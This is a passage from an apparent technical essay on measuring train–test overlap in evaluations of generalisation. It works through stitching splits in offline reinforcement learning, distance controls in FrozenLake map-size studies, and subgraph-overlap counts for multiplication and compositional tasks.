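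Strict controls also leave less training data. Tong and colleagues varied the share of a map's cells that appeared in training questions, while keeping the number of training records fixed, and then tested the models on other maps. When training covered 4% of the cells, the success rate was between 8% and 29%, depending on how many different goals each start was paired with. At 32% coverage it was between 47% and 91%, and above 64% it levelled off at about 90% as long as each start had at least four goals. Holding out a fifth of the cells therefore has little effect on the score, but holding out most of them would lower it for reasons unrelated to overlap. The evaluator can separate the two effects by training a second model on a set that has the same number of routes and cells but includes the test pairs.

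### Stitching

Solving a problem by joining parts of different training routes is called *stitching*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the outcomes of its actions, often using a fixed collection of recorded runs. Ghugare and colleagues define a test of stitching as one in which the start and the goal each occur in the training data, but never in the same run. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, state a second requirement, that the runs together must cover the path from start to goal.

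A random split doesn't test whether a model can connect a start and goal that were never paired in training. In an example from Ghugare and colleagues, one agent always travels from place 1 through place 3 to place 4, and another always travels from place 2 through place 3 to place 5. The data contain both halves of a route from 2 to 4, but neither agent ever travels the whole route. If an evaluator sets aside a random tenth of the runs, the pair 2 to 4 will be missing from both the training and test sets, however many runs are recorded. The held-out runs therefore test only whether the model can repeat the two familiar journeys.

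Ghugare and colleagues found this problem in D4RL, a widely used benchmark of recorded runs for reinforcement learning, whose maze datasets researchers had treated as a test of stitching. Most of the test pairs in those mazes were already in the training distribution, because the test starts and goals came from much the same regions as the recorded runs. Good scores on the mazes therefore didn't require stitching.

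They collected new data on the same mazes, keeping each data-collecting agent in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions. The test routes ran from one region to another. They also randomised starts and goals within each region, because in the original data the direction of travel depended largely on location. Along the top row of one maze, for instance, the agent always moved right. Two methods that learn by imitating recorded moves did poorly on the new test. Neither ten times as much data nor a deeper network helped one of them much. Replacing some training goals with places further along another run that passed nearby improved one of the methods on five of six tasks. This gives the model start–goal pairs that no single run contains.

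A model can pass even a correct stitching split by accident. On a five-place problem similar to the one above, 3 of 10 training attempts produced a model that solved the stitching task. All three models had learned to make the same first move whatever the goal, and that move happened to be right. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct move depended on the goal, all 10 attempts failed.

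A newer benchmark, OGBench, offers data both with and without the long routes. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) describes two datasets for each maze, each with a million steps. The "navigate" dataset contains 1,000-step runs, and the "stitch" dataset breaks those runs into 200-step pieces. By the formula above, this removes about four fifths of the forward pairs, including every pair more than 200 steps apart. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both kinds. According to *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025), one kind of dataset in its OGBench tasks includes full demonstrations for any start and goal in the evaluation, while tasks with the other kind can only be solved by stitching. Scores from the two kinds of data therefore support different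 claims, even on the same maze.

### Where the pieces meet

Two training routes may share a cell at which the model can change from one to the other, or they may only come close. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, distinguish three cases by what the training data contain:

- No stitching: the data contain complete routes of the same kind as the test route.
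- Exact stitching: one route runs from the start to some waypoint and another runs from the same waypoint to the goal.
- Generalised stitching: there are routes from the start and routes to the goal, but no waypoint that connects them.

They also call a test *closed* if the solution stays among states that occurred in training, and *open* if a typical good solution passes through new ones. A failure on an open test may only mean that the agent couldn't handle an unfamiliar state. For a single agent in a maze, the state is the agent's cell, so the test is closed if the training routes visit every cell on the solution. It is much harder to guarantee that a test is closed when there are objects to move.

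Their experiments used a grid on which an agent carries boxes to target cells. For the exact-stitching test, the agent learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A method based on temporal-difference learning was almost perfect with one box but scored 0% with four. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, so what it learns on one route can pass to another where they meet. Two Monte Carlo methods, which learn only from what happened later in the same run, did much worse on the diagonal test than in training, even with one box. With several boxes the test is open because an agent that carries one box to the far quarter too early creates an arrangement it has never seen, and many of the failures looked like this.

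The generalised test was closed, and the results were better. During training some boxes were already on their targets, and at test time none were. One Monte Carlo method did well at moving four boxes after training that had never required moving more than three. Larger networks also narrowed the gap between training and test scores for both types of method. These results partly conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' conclusion that methods without temporal-difference learning can't be expected to stitch. But the studies differ in their training data as well as the split, since Bortkiewicz and colleagues let their agents gather new experience during training, while Ghugare and colleagues used fixed recordings. An evaluator who reports a stitching score should say which of the three cases it covers and whether the test is closed.

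### New maps and longer routes

Tong and colleagues, whose models did well on new maps and badly on longer routes, state their controls formally. Let P be the set of ordered start–goal pairs in a dataset, V the set of cells on its map and A the connections between them. Three conditions define the tests:

- New pairs: P_test and P_train have no pair in common.
- New map: V_test and V_train have no cell in common, and A_test differs from A_train.
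- Longer routes: the pairs are new, and the longest training route is no longer than the shortest test route.

Because every cell has its own name, an exact copy of the training map with new names would satisfy the condition for a new map. The training map was a 50 × 40 grid with some connections blocked, and the three test maps were grids of 30 × 30, 40 × 40 and 50 × 50 with different blockages, so none of them was an exact copy. Small patches of a test map could still match patches of the training map. The condition for longer routes allows test and training routes to be equal in length, although the accompanying text says that test routes must be strictly longer. An evaluator should use the strict version, because it also prevents a test route from being contained in a training route. If B and C are 25 moves apart, no training route of 20 moves can include both.

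The models were eight-layer transformers trained from scratch. Each question gave only the names of the start and goal cells, so the model had to have learned the map already. It answered in compass directions, because a list of cell names would have been easier to memorise. Any shortest route counted as correct. After training on a fifth of the available records, the model solved an average of 94% of the questions on the three test maps when the routes were no longer than those in training. When the same number of records covered fewer questions, with 32 solutions each, success fell to 82%.

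The training routes had at most 20 moves. On longer routes, success fell by nearly the same amount on the training map and the test maps. Success also fell when the researchers accepted any legal route to the goal, so missing the shortest route doesn't fully explain the failure.

One possible explanation is that longer routes contain more difficult stretches. To test this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into halves within the training length and gave the model each half as a separate question.

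| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route solved | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Both halves solved separately | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole route solved, when both halves are solvable | 0.811 | 0.589 |

The success rate on whole routes is the second row times the third, plus a small share (0.082 and 0.061) in which the model solved the whole route but not both halves. If the third row had stayed at 0.811, success on the longest routes would have been 0.811 × 0.796 + 0.061, or about 0.71 instead of 0.53. So about 18 points of the 24-point fall came from routes whose halves the model could solve. Tong and colleagues attribute this to instability when the model applies a learned rule many times in a row. The model may instead be unable to find a good halfway cell, which the separate questions supply and the full question doesn't.

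For test routes of 30 moves, adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding far more routes of 22 or 24 moves helped only a little. Containment is unlikely to be the main cause of this difference. It could explain why the 32-move routes helped more, since each includes three pairs that are 30 moves apart and a 24-move route includes none. But an 80-move route includes 51 such pairs, and adding routes of that length made the model worse. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who claims length extrapolation has to check the longest routes in the training data, because a few of them can determine the result.

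*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) seems to report the opposite result. A model trained on paths of three to five steps produced accurate paths of more than ten steps on a network it had memorised. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may prefer likely paths over the shortest ones. If so, some of the long answers may have been detours between places only a few steps apart rather than examples of length extrapolation. The relevant length is that of the shortest solution, which start–goal distance only approximates.

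### What the model already knew about the new maps

Tong and colleagues first trained their model on 10 million random walks. These covered the test maps too, so they could have revealed some of the answers. The researchers made the walks much longer than any route in the later training so that they wouldn't teach the model to take short routes.

An appendix reports that after training on random walks alone, every route the model produced was legal, but none was a shortest route, and on average the routes were about 14 times as long as necessary. After further training on shortest paths, 97% were shortest routes. The model therefore learned to choose short routes from this later training, which used only the training map.

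The check doesn't show that the answers were absent from the walks. The walks contained about 1.3 billion tokens across four maps with 7,000 cells in total, so they left each cell roughly 186,000 times on average. If each step was equally likely to go to any of three neighbours, a particular five-move route would appear about 760 times and a particular ten-move route about three times. The walks therefore probably contained many of the shorter test routes, though nothing marked them as shortest. A particular 13-move route, the average length in the shortest-path training, would have about a one in nine chance of appearing.

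A better check would be to search the walks for each test pair's shortest routes, then compare the success rate on pairs whose routes appear with the rate on pairs the same distance apart whose routes don't. Leaving the test maps out of the walks wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would then know nothing about the cells named in the question.

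## Separating larger maps from longer problems

Here is the example maze again, this time inside a 7 × 7 map with open cells around it.

```
. . . . . . .
. . S . # # .
. . # . # . .
. . . . . . .
. . # . . G .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
```

A 7 × 7 map can't have the same canonical form as a 4 × 4 one, so a search for duplicates would treat this maze as new. But the same six moves are still a shortest route from start to goal, so a model that solves it has handled a larger map without having to find a longer route.

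*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Flammarion and colleagues, 2026) tested larger maps and longer problems separately in FrozenLake. It is the first version of the study whose map sizes came up in the discussion of duplicates. A later version kept the design and added new training formats and harder tests.

### The task and the training data

*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a visual planning benchmark that includes FrozenLake, with the player, goal and holes placed at random on square maps. The model sees the whole map and must list every move. In their tests, Neuhaus and colleagues accept any route that reaches the goal without entering a hole, even if it isn't the shortest.

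They further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, on 1,000 solved maps of sizes 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. They then tested it on other maps of those sizes and on 200 maps of each size from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10.

The maps and solutions stayed the same, but different copies of the model learned them in different formats. The input could be an image, a grid of symbols, a written description giving the row and column of each object, or a compact list of coordinates. Some copies learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write out their reasoning first, in one of these styles:

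- Description reasoning notes which way the goal lies, checks for a hole and picks a move.
- Grid or coordinate reasoning records the state of the map after each move. The researchers also combined it with description reasoning.
- A* reasoning works through A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first and keeps a list of the others to come back to.

### Controlling the distance

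The study measures start–goal distance as the larger of the vertical and horizontal gaps between the two cells. If the start is in row s₁ and column s₂, and the goal is in row g₁ and column g₂, then

d∞ = max(|s₁ − g₁|, |s₂ − g₂|).

The distance d∞ between two cells is the larger of their horizontal and vertical distances, so it is at most 5 on a 6 × 6 map. If the start and goal on a 10 × 10 map have a d∞ of 5 or less, they fit inside a 6 × 6 square, and the problem may be no longer than those in training. If d∞ is 6 or more, no training map could contain both cells, even if rotated or mirrored. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore made a separate test set for each larger size, using only maps where the start and goal have d∞ ≥ 6.

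The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Input | Reasoning | Training sizes | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, d∞ ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | none | 74 | 31 | 1 |
| Description | none | 83 | 52 | 8 |
| Description | description | 86 | 58 | 2 |
| Grid | grid + description | 91 | 59 | 41 |
| Coordinates | none | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Coordinates | description | 91 | 59 | 9 |
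| Coordinates | coordinates + description | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| Coordinates | A* | 98 | 89 | 74 |

The model that reads and reasons in descriptions appears to do about as well as the one that reads and redraws a grid (58% and 59%) when distance is not controlled. Controlling for distance lowers their scores to 2% and 41%.

Among the coordinate models, the form of the reasoning matters more than the form of the input. All four receive the same text, but only those that record the search or the current position do well at long distances. Description reasoning repeats "move up" without stating the player's new position, so the model has to track it some other way. The researchers similarly suggest that redrawing the map helps the model track its progress.

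Specialised systems also score lower when distance is controlled for. *LatentUM* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on the VSP benchmark for a model that generates an internal picture of the map after each move. In Neuhaus and colleagues' tests, the model solved 99% of maps of the training sizes, 27% of larger maps and 4% of those with d∞ ≥ 6.

Some FrozenLake training data also contains plain copies of test maps. *JUICE* (2026), which presents another image-based model, checked 6,000 problems used to train one variant of LatentUM and found that 61 matched maps in the VSP benchmark. These are only 1% of the training set, but VSP has just 400 maps of sizes 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, so up to 15% of the test maps at those sizes could be copies.

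A study can also test new map sizes without testing any new distances. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) trains a model on even sizes from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 and tests it on both those sizes and the odd sizes in between. Every start–goal pair on a 9 × 9 map would also fit on a 10 × 10 map, so good results on odd sizes are evidence that the model can interpolate between familiar sizes, not that it can solve longer problems.

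### How many of the larger maps were longer problems

If the start and goal are placed uniformly at random on a 7 × 7 map, 92% of pairs are within the training distance, at most 5 rows and 5 columns apart. There are 49 combinations of start row and goal row, and the rows are six apart in only two of them (1 and 7, or 7 and 1). That leaves 47, and the same is true for columns, so 47² = 2,209 combinations have both gaps at 5 or less. Subtracting the 49 in which the start and goal are the same cell leaves 2,160 of the 2,352 possible pairs.

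The share is 82% for 8 × 8 maps, 72% for 9 × 9 and 64% for 10 × 10. The average over the four sizes is 77%, so a model could score 77% on "larger maps" without solving any problem at an unfamiliar distance.

The mixture formula from the opening section gives a rough check against the 7 × 7 scores. The description model solved 67% of 6 × 6 maps and 7% of 7 × 7 maps with d∞ ≥ 6. If nearby pairs on a 7 × 7 map are as hard as 6 × 6 maps, its score on 7 × 7 maps at random distances should be

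0.918 × 0.67 + 0.082 × 0.07 = 0.62.

The reported score is 67%, which is reasonably close given a standard error of about 3 points. But for the model that reasons in coordinates and descriptions, the same calculation predicts 86% and the reported score is 97%. The 6 × 6 maps seem to be harder than nearby pairs on the new 7 × 7 maps. The 6 × 6 maps come from an older dataset and may have more holes. About a tenth of the training maps need a detour, which is a lot for small maps if only one cell in ten is a hole.

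It is therefore better to work backwards through the formula to find how well each model must have done on nearby pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | 7 × 7, any distance | 7 × 7, d∞ ≥ 6 | 7 × 7, d∞ ≤ 5 (calculated) | 10 × 10, any distance | 10 × 10, d∞ ≥ 6 | 10 × 10, d∞ ≤ 5 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, with description reasoning | 67 | 7 | 72 | 46 | 1 | 72 |
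| Grid, with grid + description | 83 | 65 | 85 | 35 | 20 | 44 |
| Coordinates, with coordinates + description | 97 | 89 | 98 | 88 | 77 | 94 |
| LatentUM | 56 | 13 | 60 | 16 | 1 | 25 |

The description model's score falls from 67% to 46% as the maps grow, almost entirely because the test set contains fewer nearby pairs and the model fails on distant ones. Map size itself has little effect. The model's calculated success on nearby pairs is the same on the smallest and largest maps, and between 72% and 77% on the two sizes in between.

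LatentUM and the grid model differ in that their success on nearby pairs also drops sharply on larger maps, so unfamiliar distance can't be the only cause of their failures. A single average over larger maps doesn't show this difference.

These calculations are approximate. The shares are based on an assumption of uniform placement, not on counts from the actual test maps. Neuhaus and colleagues report average distances slightly shorter than uniform placement would give (3.27 against 3.29 for 7 × 7 maps, and 4.47 against 4.68 for 10 × 10), so the true share of nearby pairs may be a little higher. The success rates for distant pairs come from a separate set of maps. Each score is based on 200 maps, so the calculated figures for 10 × 10 maps could easily be off by 5 points or more.

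### Holding map size fixed

Larger maps are still unfamiliar in size even when the distance is controlled. To remove that difference, the researchers placed every training map at a random position inside a random 10 × 10 map. They trained new models on these maps and tested them on 10 × 10 maps with distances from 2 to 9, so every test map had a familiar size and only the distances above 5 were new.

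The paper's claim that embedding a map doesn't change the correct path is true in that the stored moves remain correct, but the added cells can open up an easier route. For example, one original training map needed at least six turns on any shortest route, while none of the embedded maps did.

These are the success rates, in percent, of the models that read coordinates:

| Reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
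|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 83 | 69 | 43 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description | 84 | 73 | 65 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinates + description | 95 | 94 | 89 | 74 | 75 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| A* | 99 | 98 | 96 | 89 | 85 | 63 | 56 | 46 |

The answer-only model scores 43% at distance 5 and 1% at distance 6, the first distance missing from its training data. The researchers take drops like this as a sign that such models don't usually learn an algorithm for the task.

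That may be right, but the model may also have trouble writing down the answer. Reaching a goal six rows away takes at least six moves in one direction, and hardly any training answers contain that many. The model had little practice even with five, since only the 400 original 6 × 6 maps allow a distance of 5. Under uniform placement, about 44 of the 1,000 training maps would have that distance.

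*JUICE* provides some evidence that a model can find a route but fail to write it down correctly. Its model both draws a route on the map and writes the moves. The training maps were no larger than 6 × 6 and excluded duplicates and every map in the VSP benchmark. On 100 benchmark maps of size 8 × 8, the model drew a shortest route on 96, but its written moves reached the goal on only 69. If the maps follow uniform placement, about 18 of them have unfamiliar distances, so the model must have drawn correct routes for most of those. Scoring only the written moves would therefore underestimate how well the model plans.

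Fixing the map size doesn't always make the test easier. In this design, the coordinates-plus-description model solved about 59% of problems with d∞ ≥ 6, when distances are weighted by how often they occur on a 10 × 10 map. The version trained on small maps solved 77%, despite never having seen a 10 × 10 map. Perhaps the irrelevant holes around each embedded maze made the training data harder to learn from, or training on several map sizes helped.

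### Route length

Distance and route length are related but can differ, because a wall can force a long route between two nearby cells. The shortest route takes up to 14 moves in the training maps and up to 18 in the test maps. Among models that read grids, those with no reasoning or only description reasoning rarely solved maps that needed more than nine moves. Few training maps had routes that long. The model with both grid and description reasoning still solved some maps that needed 13 moves.

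The researchers also retrained that model without the ten training maps whose routes were longer than ten moves. It performed about as well as before and still solved some maps needing 11 or 12 moves, so those few long routes don't seem to explain its success. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding about 1% of longer routes raised the score sharply.

### Routes that need detours

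A short problem on a small map can still be hard:

```
S # G
. . .
. . .
```

The start–goal distance is 2, but the shortest route takes four moves (down, right, right, up). The route uses three directions, and its first move leaves the goal's row.

Description reasoning gives a model little help here. The program that wrote the training examples first looks for a move towards the goal, then for any other open move. After the step down, up and right both lead towards the goal. Up is open, but it leads straight back to the start. The next move in the training example is to the right because that is the next move in the stored solution, and the written reasoning does not explain the choice.

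The standard maps rarely expose this weakness. In the main test sets, 1,804 of 2,000 maps have a shortest route that uses only one or two directions, and 1,881 have a shortest route with at most two turns. The later version of the study therefore adds maps on which every shortest route needs at least three directions, or at least five turns. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model | Test maps | Training sizes | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, d∞ ≥ 6 |
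|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates + description | three directions | 61 | 22 | 15 |
| Coordinates + description | four directions | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Coordinates + description | five turns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A* | three directions | 88 | 48 | 35 |
| A* | four directions | 52 | 17 | 4 |
| A* | five turns | 46 | 11 | 13 |

The model that passed the distance control with 83% solves only 14% of four-direction maps, even at the sizes it trained on. A* reasoning does better, as expected of a method that can return to cells it skipped, but it also fails on most of the larger maps.

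The larger three-direction maps also have more holes and longer routes. They average about 18 holes, while a hole probability of 0.1 would give about seven. Their routes average about nine moves, which is longer than usual for random start–goal pairs. Route length can't be the main explanation for the 22% score, however, because the coordinates-plus-description model scored 83% on standard maps with uniform placement and d∞ ≥ 6, which also need about nine moves on average. The study doesn't separate the effect of detours from that of extra holes.

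Extra solutions for the same training maps helped. One dataset added routes up to four moves longer than the shortest, with at most three routes per map, and another added every shortest route. The two datasets are almost the same size (2,761 and 2,756 examples). On larger three-direction maps, the model trained with some longer routes solved 37%, and the one trained only on shortest routes solved 26%. A plausible reason is that longer routes contain more moves away from the goal, which are rare in shortest routes on the standard maps.

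Further training on detours helped much more. After another 1,000 four-direction maps, the A* model's success on four-direction tests rose from 52% to 96% at the training sizes, from 17% to 55% on larger maps and from 4% to 32% on those with d∞ ≥ 6. Its success on five-turn maps also rose, from 11% to 52% on larger maps at any distance. The extra training maps weren't selected by number of turns, but four-direction routes necessarily have several, so the five-turn maps aren't a wholly new kind of problem. Ten extra maps were too few to help and lowered some scores.

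Once a model has trained on four-direction maps, a four-direction test no longer shows that it can handle an unfamiliar structure. Small test maps may also be exact copies of training maps. Across all arrangements of start, goal and holes, only 180 different 3 × 3 maps require exactly three directions, and only eight require four. (The study gives no 3 × 3 results for four directions.) If the extra three-direction training maps included a few hundred of size 3 × 3, nearly every three-direction 3 × 3 test map would be a copy of one of them. The gains on larger maps are much better evidence of generalisation.

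### What changed between the versions

According to the abstract of the first version, most of the models generalised very little to larger maps once the researchers controlled for trivial matches with the training data. This was a fair summary, since the best model, which used grids, solved 41% of larger maps with d∞ ≥ 6, and most of the others solved less than a quarter.

A shorter version for a 2026 workshop had already dropped that conclusion. In it, Neuhaus and colleagues emphasise that generalisation depends largely on the format of the maps and the reasoning, and that adding solutions greatly improves it. In the later full version, maps given as coordinates, combined with coordinate and description reasoning, yield a score of 83% at d∞ ≥ 6, which rises to between 85% and 91% with added solutions. Adding up to three solutions per map also raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B,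 from 87% to 93%.

The distance control, the 1,000 training maps and the original model stayed the same. The scores for the old formats also stayed the same, and description reasoning still falls from 58% to 2%. The first version was right about the models it tested, but its discussion generalised too far from those results to written reasoning as a whole. A model can learn from small maps to solve problems at distances absent from its training data if its training examples show it how to keep track of its position.

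Adding solutions gives the model nearly three times as many training examples, or more. It also lengthens training, because the number of passes through the data stayed at ten. Longer training alone had little effect on the formats for which the researchers tried it. Some of the added routes are longer than any shortest route on the same map, so an evaluator claiming length extrapolation also has to count the moves in these routes. The distance claim is unaffected, because the start and goal of every training map do not move.

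The later version still finds a limit to generalisation, but in a different place. Distance no longer stops the best models, and detours do.

### Newer models

Both versions describe FrozenLake as hard for leading models, citing a 46% average for GPT-4o on maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, but GPT-4o was released in 2024. Wu and colleagues found that it solved 68% of 3 × 3 maps but only 23% of 8 × 8 maps. *Visual Planning* (2025) reported 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own FrozenLake test. In *ViSkill* (2026), where models move step by step and see the result, GPT-5 solved 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

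More recent models do better still on similar mazes. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on newly generated mazes with random walls. When the models had to give the whole route at once, GPT-6.1 solved 89% of the mazes from images and 82% from text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98% from images and 99% from text. When the models could move a few steps at a time, they scored between 96% and 100%.

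These scores don't separate distance from map size. *From Pixels to BFS* comes closer because it puts the start and goal on opposite edges, so distance grows with maze size. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the paper's 100 main mazes, which go up to 13 × 13, but only four of ten at 20 × 20. It hit its output limit at that size, so the failures may reflect a lack of room to work through a long route rather than an inability to handle long distances.

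Small open models have improved too. When given coordinates but no FrozenLake training by the researchers, Qwen3.5-2B solved 98% of maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, 89% of larger ones and 78% of those with d∞ ≥ 6. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 20%, 10% and 3% under the same conditions. Detours remain difficult for the newer model, which solved 30% of four-direction maps with d∞ ≥ 6.

Training Qwen3.5-2B on the 1,000 small maps with coordinate and description reasoning lowered its score at d∞ ≥ 6 from 78% to 50%. The first version of the study took low scores before training as confirmation that FrozenLake was not in Qwen2.5-VL's original training data. That argument doesn't work for a model that scores 98% before training. A distance of 6 is new relative to the 1,000 maps, but Qwen3.5-2B's original training data may have included far longer routes.

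## Counting the solution steps already seen in training

A calculation can be new as a whole even if the training data contain most of its steps. A search for copied problems won't find this overlap, so the evaluator has to write out each test solution as a set of connected steps, then look for those steps, singly and in groups, in the training solutions.

### Writing a solution as a graph

To calculate 7 × 49 by long multiplication, you first multiply 7 × 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. You then multiply 7 × 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. A *computation graph* of this solution has a node for every value and an arrow from each value to the ones calculated from it. The *depth* of a value is the number of arrows on the longest path to it from one of the original digits.

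To measure overlap, the evaluator takes the *subgraph* for each calculated value, which is the part of the graph containing that value and everything used to calculate it. In 7 × 49, the subgraph for 34 contains the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, and the carry. The table shows which subgraphs of 7 × 49 also occur in each of three other problems.

| Step in 7 × 49 | Depth | In 7 × 89 | In 7 × 43 | In 7 × 149 |
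|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 = 63 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 × 4 = 28 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| write 3 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| carry 6 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 28 + 6 = 34 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| join 34 and 3 | 4 | no | no | no |

A model trained on 7 × 89 and 7 × 43 has practised both products and the carry, but not the addition. A model trained on 7 × 149 has practised every step except the last.

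There are 810 ways to multiply a digit from 1 to 9 by a two-digit number. If 7 × 49 is the test problem and the other 809 are in training, 17 training problems include the step 7 × 9 and 17 include 7 × 4, but none adds 28 and 6. Removing copies of the test problem therefore leaves a lot of overlap in single steps but none in the deepest subgraphs.

The count also depends on what the evaluator accepts as a match. If the operations must match but the numbers can differ, every problem of this size has the same graph. The graph is also specific to one solution method, so a model that works out 7 × 50 − 7 uses none of the steps in the table.

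### What *Faith and Fate* found

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of measuring overlap in *Faith and Fate*. They tested language models on three tasks: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It was almost perfect on new problems of the kinds in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones, even when the training examples included the solution steps.

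For multiplication and the list problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the subgraphs of each test solution occurred in training. Subgraphs from correctly answered problems occurred significantly more often than those from wrongly answered problems. Both frequencies approached zero at large depths, as expected when no test problem is in the training set. They concluded that the models were probably matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying a general method.

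Some answers seemed to come from memory. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training examples, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. The researchers suggest that the original training data may have included many of these products without the working.

The subgraph result is weaker evidence of copying, and the paper describes it as a correlation. One problem is that the measure's formal definition uses the graph of the steps the model wrote, which may differ from the correct solution. A mistake such as 7 × 9 = 62 won't match any correct training solution, and neither will anything calculated from it. Wrong answers would then show less overlap than right ones, even if training had covered both groups of problems equally well. An evaluator can avoid this by counting subgraphs of the correct solution instead.

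### Common steps may also be easy

Even with the correct solutions, frequent steps may be easier. If two digits from 0 to 9 are multiplied at random, 42 of the 100 possible pairs give a carry of 0, and only 9 × 9 gives a carry of 8. Adding 0 is also the easiest addition, so a model that never copied anything could still make more mistakes with the rare carries.

Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, have the same problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) point out in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that the usual generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. It also discards puzzles whose answers fall outside a fixed range, which removes far more multiplications and divisions than additions. The most common patterns are therefore also among the simplest.

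Park and colleagues instead chose the pattern first and then found numbers to fit, so all patterns were about equally common. Large differences in difficulty remained. Their smallest model was right 88% of the time when dividing one two-number expression by another, but only 61% of the time when dividing a single number by a three-number expression. Pattern frequency in the training puzzles can't explain that gap. A plausible reason is that the model has to write the division sign before working out the complicated part that follows.

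Later work also changed the explanation for the failures in multiplication. Dziri and colleagues had suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) instead attributes the usual failure to the standard training method. It examines a transformer that learned the long-range connections between digits after being trained to do internally the working it would otherwise write out. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models without long reasoning did very poorly on multiplication, and those that could write thousands of words of working did better. The subgraph count is still useful, but the 2023 scores don't show a fixed limit on what transformers can learn.

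### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Counting solution steps shows whether they appeared in training, but not whether training contained enough evidence for a model to combine them. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account of one way to combine them.

Suppose the training data contain A B P → U and C D P → U. The fragments A B and C D give the same result in the same context, P. If the data also contain A B Q → V, a learner can substitute C D for A B and predict C D Q → V.

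Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. A test input is within *k-coverage* if swapping equivalent fragments, one or more times, can turn it into a training input. By this definition, pattern matching can only work within coverage, and a program can calculate the coverage before anyone tests a model.

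In the main experiment, each input was a row of three symbols from a set of 50. One table mapped the first two symbols to a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second table mapped that symbol and the third input symbol to the answer. The tables were random, so a model could learn an entry only from examples. Every entry needed for a test input had been used in training, but not in the same combination.

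With 5,000 training examples, all these test inputs were within coverage at k = 1, but one shared context wasn't enough in practice. Models trained on 10,000 examples learned inputs with more supporting contexts much sooner, and still lagged on those with few even after very long training. Complete success required about 20,000 examples.

Coincidence probably explains part of this. Any two fragments have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the same intermediate symbol. If they don't, they still have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in a particular context. So about half of the fragment pairs that agree in one context do so by coincidence, compared with only about 2% of pairs that agree in two contexts.

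On a control set that needed table entries missing from training, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2%. This confirms that the design worked, but it is weak evidence about the limits of models, because nobody could infer a missing entry in a random table. Real tasks have rules that apply beyond the examples seen in training. Chang and colleagues mention properties such as commutativity (7 × 9 = 9 × 7) and the reuse of one operation in several places.

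They also found a structure for which swapping works badly. In 7 × 49, the 7 multiplies both the 4 and the 9. Replacing 7 × 9 with 9 × 7 keeps the 63, but it turns the problem into 9 × 47, which is 423 instead of 343. When one input affected the answer by two paths like this, models did not generalise fully, even under conditions that gave complete success on the simpler task. Training them to write the intermediate symbol helped but did not solve the problem.

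### Different steps, same result

In an open grid, "right, down" and "down, right" lead to the same cell. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the two sets share no sequence of moves, but a model can still learn the test answer from training.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Their models applied chains of functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, to short strings. The researchers varied the share of test chains that had the same overall effect as some training chain. For models trained only on final answers, accuracy was 4% when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when every test chain had one.

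They also replaced the functions with random letter substitutions and found no two chains of these with the same effect. Models trained on final answers scored 0% on unseen chains, even those with only two functions, while models trained to write every intermediate string remained nearly perfect. Familiarity with the functions was therefore enough to solve new chains only if the model had learned to apply them one at a time.

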